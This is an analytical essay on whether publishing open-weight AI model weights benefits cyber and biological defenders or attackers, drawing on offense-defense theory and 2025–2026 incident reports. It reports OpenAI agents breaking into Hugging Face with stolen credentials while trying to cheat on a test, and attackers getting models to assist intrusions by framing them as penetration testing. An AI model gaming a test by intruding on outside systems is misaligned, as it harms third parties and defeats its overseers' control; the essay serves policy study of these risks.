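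The turning point comes sooner if defenders search harder than attackers. Suppose attackers find two flaws and defenders find four, which leaves attackers with an average of 1.2 that defenders have missed. If a new tool doubles what both sides find, that number falls to 0.8. If both sides had started with two, the same tool would have raised it from 1.6 to 2.4. This supports Saxe's argument that defenders benefit from more people and chips, if they use them on the software that attackers will target.

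Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. If both sides use the same AGI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders because each repair is more likely to block something an attacker has found. This supports giving defenders the attackers' model, but it equally supports giving it to them early and privately.

They also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If companies used an AGI to write far more software without checking it properly, defenders might never catch up. Nobody knows how many flaws today's programs contain, so nobody can say how close defenders are to finding most of them. The Glasswing partners' 129,000 verified vulnerabilities might be most of the flaws in their software or only a small part.

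The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover every possible point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because its own missiles sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if it fired enough of them. Suppose each defensive missile has a 50 per cent chance of stopping its target. If the attacker and the ship each fire ten missiles, five get through on average. If they each fire a hundred, fifty get through, so in this example more weapons on both sides always help the attacker.

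Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. These attacks seem closer to the missile case, at least for now, because nobody can prepare a vaccine against every pathogen an attacker might design.

### What a head start buys

Attackers and defenders who get the same tool on the same day do not benefit equally, because repairs take time to install. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a working exploit exists. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and persuade the owners of perhaps a million computers to install it.

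A purely illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a patch is ready on day 0 and that owners fix half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. The share still exposed on day *d* is

0.5<sup>*d*/30</sup>.

If attackers get the tool at the same time as defenders and need five days to write an exploit, 89 per cent of the machines are still exposed when they attack. If they can't attack until day 60, 25 per cent are still exposed. The delay protects nearly two-thirds of all the machines, even though both sides end up with the same tool.

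If maintainers need two weeks to write the patch, which was about the average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, every machine is exposed on day 5 and about 35 per cent still are on day 60. The delay still helps defenders a great deal, though maintainers spend some of it writing the patch.

The benefit also depends on how fast owners install patches. If they take 360 days to fix half of their machines, as they might with factory controllers or hospital equipment, 89 per cent are still exposed on day 60. The share would take almost two years to fall to 25 per cent. A head start long enough to protect web browsers may therefore do little to protect power stations.

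Patches can also help attackers, who can study them to learn what was wrong. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that fixing flaws might do net harm. As Anderson summarises the argument, fixing one of a program's many independent flaws hardly makes the program harder to attack, but it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. EternalBlue shows that many machines can remain unpatched two months after a fix is released. Rescorla's argument is weaker if an AGI finds most of a program's flaws, because a patched copy would then be much safer.

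### When disclosure helps security

In 2004 the lawyer Peter Swire proposed a model of when disclosing information helps security, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. The answer depends on how much the disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire used the model to explain how programmers could be right that there is "no security through obscurity" and a wartime slogan could also be right that loose lips sink ships.

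| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military secrets |

Publishing a web server's code usually falls under open source, and publishing a minefield map falls under military secrets. Facts everyone already knows are in the public domain. Warning banks about a new kind of fraud would fall under information sharing, because it helps the banks but might also teach other criminals the method.

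AGI weights would probably fall under information sharing too, since they would help both attackers and defenders a great deal. Whether to publish them then depends on whether the owner can reach defenders without also reaching attackers. Swire concluded that disclosure is more useful when there are many independent users, when there is no way to communicate only with the friendly ones, and when nobody can order users to improve their defences. These conditions are very close to premise 4. They describe hundreds of thousands of small software maintainers fairly well, but not the large companies in Glasswing, which Anthropic can identify and supply through ordinary accounts.

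Swire also explained why secrecy often fails in computer security. His 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but later ones learn to walk around it. Hackers can try the same program thousands of times with little effort and tell one another what they find, so a hidden trick in the program soon stops working. A hidden camera may stay useful because intruders never learn where it is.

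People who use an AI model over the internet can test its refusals repeatedly and may find a question that gets past them, but this doesn't give them the model's weights. The usual argument against obscurity is therefore a good reason to expect a closed AGI's safeguards to fail sometimes, though it gives little reason to think its weights can't stay secret.

Aitel (2004), who worked in computer security, objected that Swire had made computer and physical security seem too alike. He pointed out that people notice if someone steals a chair but may not know if someone has hacked them. If defenders don't notice an attack, only the attacker learns from it. This makes repeated attacks more dangerous than the story of the pit suggests and gives attackers another advantage when both sides have the same tool.

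### Who gains from publication

Disclosure rules that suit software flaws may not suit AI. In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them criticised the months-long delay by pointing out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

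Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers had borrowed such arguments without checking whether they applied. They propose asking several questions about each kind of publication:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another?
- Would defenders already have it?
- Can each side understand and use it?
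- How many more people would work on a defence if they knew about the problem?
- Does an effective defence exist?
- Can it spread cheaply to everyone who needs it?

They leave out the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Every research group could say this, and then all would publish. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help some attackers much more than others. Those who gain the most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. This group is larger if very few people could make the discovery, and larger still if anyone can use the result, as with a ready-made exploit.

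Releasing AGI weights would probably widen the gap between how many people can build the tool and how many can use it. Only a few organisations could train the model, but a beginner could ask it what to do. Some people would still lack the money or hardware, but renting a server for a week costs far less than training an AGI. This suggests that *k*, the harm done by the other people a release would equip, could be large.

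Some defenders would gain more from a release than others. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and might have built something similar themselves, so they would gain less than a small hospital that could afford to run the AGI and had staff to act on what it found.

In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress. They were also writing about AI far less capable than an AGI, but whether a cheap defence exists seems just as important for a stronger system.

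### Defences that no one can download

Defenders are best placed in software, because it can be repaired faster than most other things. A company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to computers all over the world, and a website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of locks. Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the shape of the master key from an ordinary one. He said that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. Each building's owner would have to pay to replace the locks and give up a useful system. Even if a computer could find such a weakness in an afternoon, people would still have to replace the locks in every affected building.

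An attacker can fly a drone at any of hundreds of points on an oil refinery, from almost any direction, so the refinery's owner can't stop attacks by blocking one route. An AGI might design better defences, but someone would still have to build and install them at each refinery.

Weaknesses in how people behave can be harder to fix than weaknesses in buildings. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's usually sensible trust in a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, and the software would sometimes flag a real executive. If the detector were public, criminals could also test their fakes against it and adjust them until it no longer detected them.

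Biology may be the most dangerous case. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and even when a vaccine is possible, people have to test it, make it and distribute it. An AGI could speed up vaccine research, perhaps by a lot, but it would also speed up the work of someone trying to make a new virus. That person would not need to run safety trials or vaccinate billions of people.

Knowledge of nuclear weapons is even less useful to a defender. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that such knowledge favours attack even when both sides have it.

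Premise 3 may therefore be true for defending a hospital's network but false for protecting its patients from a new disease. A developer that publishes an AGI can't release one ability without the other, because the same weights contain both. Suppose half of the 100 units of harm in *H* comes from hacking and half from attacks for which no repair exists. If defenders' copies prevent 80 per cent of the harm from hacking and none of the rest, *h* is 10 + 50 = 60. If the thief then switches entirely to the other attacks, *h* may be even higher.

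### The floppy-disk bomb and deterrence

The floppy-disk bomb from the LessWrong thread is the extreme case, a tool with no defensive use. A second copy can at most deter an attacker who expects the victim, or the victim's friends, to strike back.

Deterrence can work between countries. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that the spread of nuclear weapons can discourage attacks by exposing attackers to retaliation. A government has cities to lose and usually can't launch a missile without revealing where it came from. But deterrence between two states can still be expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and the wars that do occur are large.

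The two sides must also judge each other's intentions. According to *Offense defense balance* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis thought this depended partly on whether forces meant for attack look different from those meant for defence. A trench is recognisably defensive because it can't be used to invade. But an AGI file is the same whether a neighbour downloads it to find flaws in its own computers or in other people's, so a nervous government may assume the neighbour is planning an attack.

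Retaliation is much harder when nobody knows who attacked. Swire noted in 2001 that a victim who sends a virus back may hit an innocent organisation whose computers the attacker had hijacked. If a gang attacked through a hospital's network, for example, retaliation would harm the hospital. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 units from an attack and to lose 100 if the victim identifies and punishes it. The threat of punishment will deter the attacker only if the chance of being identified and punished is above 10 per cent.

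Some people would not be deterred by the threat of retaliation even if they were certain to be caught. A terrorist who intends to die in the attack has no reason to fear it, and someone who releases a virus by accident never considered it. If 100 million people had the floppy disk and only one in a million didn't care about retaliation, there would be 100 such people, any one of whom could destroy a city.

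Public copies may also add little to deterrence, even where deterrence could work. Powerful states don't need an AGI to make believable threats, since they can already answer an attack with sanctions or military force. A citizen with a downloaded AGI can hardly deter a state that has a thousand times as many computers. A small country might gain more, since it could threaten to damage a larger neighbour's power grid, but the threat would work only until the neighbour repaired the flaws that the attack relied on.

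An AGI might also make attackers easier to identify. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention political scientist Jon Lindsay's suggestion that, as cyberattacks grow in scale, hiding their origin may become difficult enough to favour defenders. If so, investigators with an AGI could deter more of the criminals who fear prison. They could do this with private access to the model, without a public release.

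## What attackers and defenders have done with open-weight models

In 2025 and 2026, attackers and defenders both used open-weight models in real break-ins. These cases are more direct evidence than comparisons with locks or missiles about premise 3, that people are safer if they have a copy too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that runs commands on a computer and uses the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI says its model was trying to cheat on a test by finding secret information, and that it used stolen login details and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers.

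Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew which model had attacked it, reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes data. The agents then collected passwords and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models.

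A language model that sorts security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion, though Hugging Face does not say which model. To find out what the agents had done, staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on their own computers to help put the events in order, list the passwords involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

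Other accounts give open models more credit than Hugging Face does. Fortune (2026) writes that the company also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, and Zuckerberg said in his August essay that open models had helped patch the flaws. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis and mentions no model in its list of repairs. It doesn't name the closed models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says they were Claude Opus and Fable.

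GLM-5.2 did not keep the agents out, but the time it saved was valuable because an intruder may still hold working passwords while staff read the log. If a person needed 30 seconds for each event, 17,000 events would take about 142 hours, or three working days for a team of six.

Without an open-weight model, Hugging Face could have read the log more slowly or used a closed model with looser safeguards. OpenAI later offered trusted access to such a model, but Hugging Face had already begun investigating with its own models by the time OpenAI's staff made contact. Hugging Face also liked keeping the attack data and stolen passwords on its own computers, which it could not have done with a model hosted elsewhere.

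Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident. The company has an interest in giving this advice because it distributes such models, but it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on closed ones. Smaller companies may find the advice hard to follow. When one reader asked below the post whether victims without a large server could do the same, another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, would be enough for GLM-5.2.

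The case gives premise 3 some support, because an open-weight model helped a victim and the attacker had not needed one. It is weaker evidence about preventing attacks. The largest published counts of flaws found and fixed with AI, such as Project Glasswing's, come from closed models. Those counts are a reason to give defenders AI tools, but not necessarily to publish weights.

### Vapor Panda

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked spying group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. According to *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), the group ran a program called ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model.

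iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX is a harness with no model of its own. It gives whatever model the user chooses a set of tools, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents. Its developer published it for penetration testing, in which people attack a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

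CrowdStrike learned about the campaign partly because the attackers were careless. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server controlling the agents sometimes exposed the group's tools, its files on targets and transcripts of the agents' work. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts, so its claim about DeepSeek is better supported than a guess based on the attack's style. CrowdStrike could not identify the second model.

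In the Chinese-linked attacks described in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese when the AI agents had to make important decisions. The agents chose the commands and tried another route when one failed. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two weaknesses in the login system and the server software, then gradually gained administrator access.

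The agents succeeded partly because of files and keys the group already had. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file taken from its mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that the organisation had probably never changed. An agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail, where it found settings for the organisation's remote-access system. It combined these with a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak to reach the internal network. A skilled person with the same files could probably have done this too.

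The agents mainly made the attacks faster. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that human intruders had typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, though not all of these were necessarily useful. Meyers said only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that one operator could probably attack more targets at once than is feasible by hand.

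Estimates of the number of victims differ widely. Help Net Security reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return. The group also tried to guess passwords at 12 or more others. But CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70 per cent of the targets, or roughly 140, were victims, including some where it had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded. The most serious intrusions included those at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East.

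CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and advised readers to install a product such as its own Falcon, so it benefits if people believe the larger figure. Bot Mutiny noted on 3 November that CrowdStrike's report cited no confirmation from a government or victim. Since then, Greece's cybersecurity chief, Michalis Bletsas, has confirmed that a known Chinese group attacked the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. The newspaper connects that attack with CrowdStrike's findings, but CrowdStrike did not name the Greek organisation.

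### Did the attackers need open weights?

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but it also sells access to models on its own computers, where it could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the attackers' account. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have run models on its own machines to save money. Without knowing whether the group used DeepSeek's service or its own machines, nobody can say how much publishing the weights contributed to the attacks.

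The group might also have used a closed model, since ARTEX works with Claude and GPT. At the price Anthropic listed for Mythos Preview, 1.4 billion input tokens would cost $35,000. At the hosted price for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, they would cost $4,200. A government could afford either for one important target. But if 200 targets each needed as many tokens, the totals would be $7 million and $840,000, so a cheap model makes a mass campaign much easier to pay for.

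Safeguards probably mattered as well. In November, the FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI explained that these models were capable, fairly cheap and lacked "observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). In The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, researchers at the Taiwanese company TeamT5 give similar reasons and say that Chinese hackers also want Western models, but need much more effort to get past the safeguards. The researchers had not recorded any attack with the more capable Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

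Vapor Panda could therefore probably have carried out its most important intrusions without an open-weight model, but it would have found it harder to attack 200 organisations in 11 days.

All of those organisations could also have downloaded DeepSeek and used it to search their own networks, where it might have found the old keys and unpatched servers. But CrowdStrike's recommendations included changing such keys, checking login messages properly and installing updates, none of which requires an AI model. The attackers needed only one operator who was ready to use the model, but a free download makes *h*, the harm to people with copies, smaller than *H* only if those people also have staff who use the model and act on the results.

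### Less skilled attackers

Vapor Panda is an experienced group, so its campaign is weak evidence about *k*, the harm done by attackers who would have had nothing without a release. Other attacks with ARTEX are better evidence of what amateurs can do. The FBI warned that the program lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, and that some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours.

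The best example is a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thought one person in China was probably responsible. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the attacker took personal information about some 67,000 people. If the attacker used DeepSeek, as many attackers using ARTEX do, an open-weight model contributed to harm that would previously have required more skill or more people. However, the attacker may not have been a beginner, since they were able to set up ARTEX and choose suitable banks.

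A closed model might not have stopped this person, because people can steal access to one. Amazon found that thieves were using ARTEX to steal the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then searching for more keys with the stolen access. That access lasts only until the company notices and cancels the key.

ARTEX is a small example of a release that its author could not undo. A Chinese engineer published it on GitHub in August 2026, and Google's researchers saw criminals and other groups using it from late that month. The engineer removed it on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained in circulation, and Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. By early November, the security company Censys could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate security testers.

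ARTEX is source code without weights, so it would have been of little use without capable models to connect to it. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release when somebody publishes a better harness, even if nobody changes the weights. A developer that tests a model only with today's tools may underestimate what people will do with it next year.

Google's Rohit Nambiar called Vapor Panda's campaign a "warning shot" from unsophisticated hackers, iTnews reports, though CrowdStrike considers the group sophisticated. Nambiar also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. That seems fair about the campaigns with ARTEX, but OpenAI's agents had already done something close to fully autonomous hacking at Hugging Face, though not for a criminal.

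### Misuse of closed models

Attackers have used closed models for similar work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The operators got the model to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security tests. Anthropic said that Claude carried out most of the campaign, although it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Anthropic detected the campaign through its monitoring, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

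A security company warned about Vapor Panda after finding an exposed server, and the campaign was still active when Kapko wrote about it on 30 October. The two campaigns were a year apart and involved different models and tools, so the larger number of targets in 2026 doesn't show how much difference open weights made. It is safer to compare the responses. Anthropic could cut off the attackers' access to its model, but no one can do that with downloaded weights.

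Cutting off a determined group's access to a closed model may only interrupt it, because the group can switch to an open-weight one. It can also use both kinds at once. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which suspected Chinese state hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. Claude Code can run with other companies' models, so this doesn't prove that the hackers used Anthropic's model.

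Developers also miss, or at least do not report, some misuse of their closed models. The Straits Times describes a Chinese company of about ten people that sells hacking software. Its staff obtained the database of a think-tank employee's Signal messages and consulted ChatGPT while building a program to decrypt it. Researchers at the security company CyCraft learned of this from screenshots left on a public shared drive. OpenAI told reporters that it was committed to detecting and stopping such abuse, but nothing in the article suggests that its monitoring had stopped this case.

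### What investigators cannot see

Several cases involving DeepSeek came to light in a similar way, when TeamT5 obtained hackers' scripts and logs and CrowdStrike found an exposed server. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

A victim who finds an intruder may still be unable to tell from its own computers which model the intruder used. In a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers ran a harness called CyberStrikeAI on their own server. The program on the victim's computer contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. The security company Kaspersky, which investigated, could tell that the attack had sped up. The intruders broke in by hand, explored for a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they installed the agent's program, they took control of the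 network's main administrator accounts within three to four days.

A model that runs on an attacker's own hardware is even harder to observe. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used or experimented with locally run language models. These signs are weaker evidence than a transcript and don't show what the models contributed. TeamT5 says it cannot always identify which model an attacker used. It attributed one attack on a Taiwanese company's email system to a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

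As with stolen weights, nobody knows what share of cases comes to light, so the number of reported cases is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Changes over time are easier to measure, but they also depend on how many attacks are detected. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in the first 30 days of October. TeamT5 says that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating work to AI. These figures seem to weaken Saxe's July claim that AI had not transformed attackers' operations. But part of CrowdStrike's increase may come from better detection, because investigators who have learned what ARTEX looks like will recognise more of its attacks. CrowdStrike's count also includes agents that use closed models as well as open ones.

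Much of what defenders do is hidden too. A bank that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in its own website has little reason to tell anyone, and prevented break-ins don't make the news. The companies that publish their successes often sell security products or distribute models. Public cases can show that both sides benefit from open-weight models, but they are too few and too selectively reported to show which benefits more.

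Some reported uses also gave attackers very little they didn't already have. TeamT5 says that one Chinese group used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains, which ordinary software has been able to do for years. Another group used it to write exploits, which takes more skill. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who had the model coordinate whole attacks on Asian organisations. Counting these three cases equally would hide how much they differ in what the model contributed.

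### Biology

The evidence from hacking is of little use for judging biological attacks, where defenders have no quick fix. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with the help of either language models or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet.

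Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, chance could hide a real effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a language model to 6 points better. The result is therefore compatible with language models giving novices no benefit or nearly doubling their chance of success.

The trial is some evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could guide almost anyone through difficult laboratory work. It doesn't show what later models can do, because they may give better advice or notice mistakes that the earlier ones missed. If open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, someone who downloads a leading open-weight model in December 2026 will probably get a more capable model than the novices had. People with some laboratory training might also benefit more than novices,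 since they could carry out instructions that a beginner would get wrong.

Tests of open-weight models mostly measure knowledge and planning, which are easier to test than laboratory work. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers imitated what a malicious user might do by retraining it to be as capable as possible in biology. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high biological risk. It was at most slightly better than other open-weight models of the time.

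Someone planning a biological attack would have gained little from the release of gpt-oss, because similar models were already available. That reasoning doesn't apply to the stronger open-weight models published since. The British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 was about hacking, so it doesn't show how much the model would help with a biological attack.
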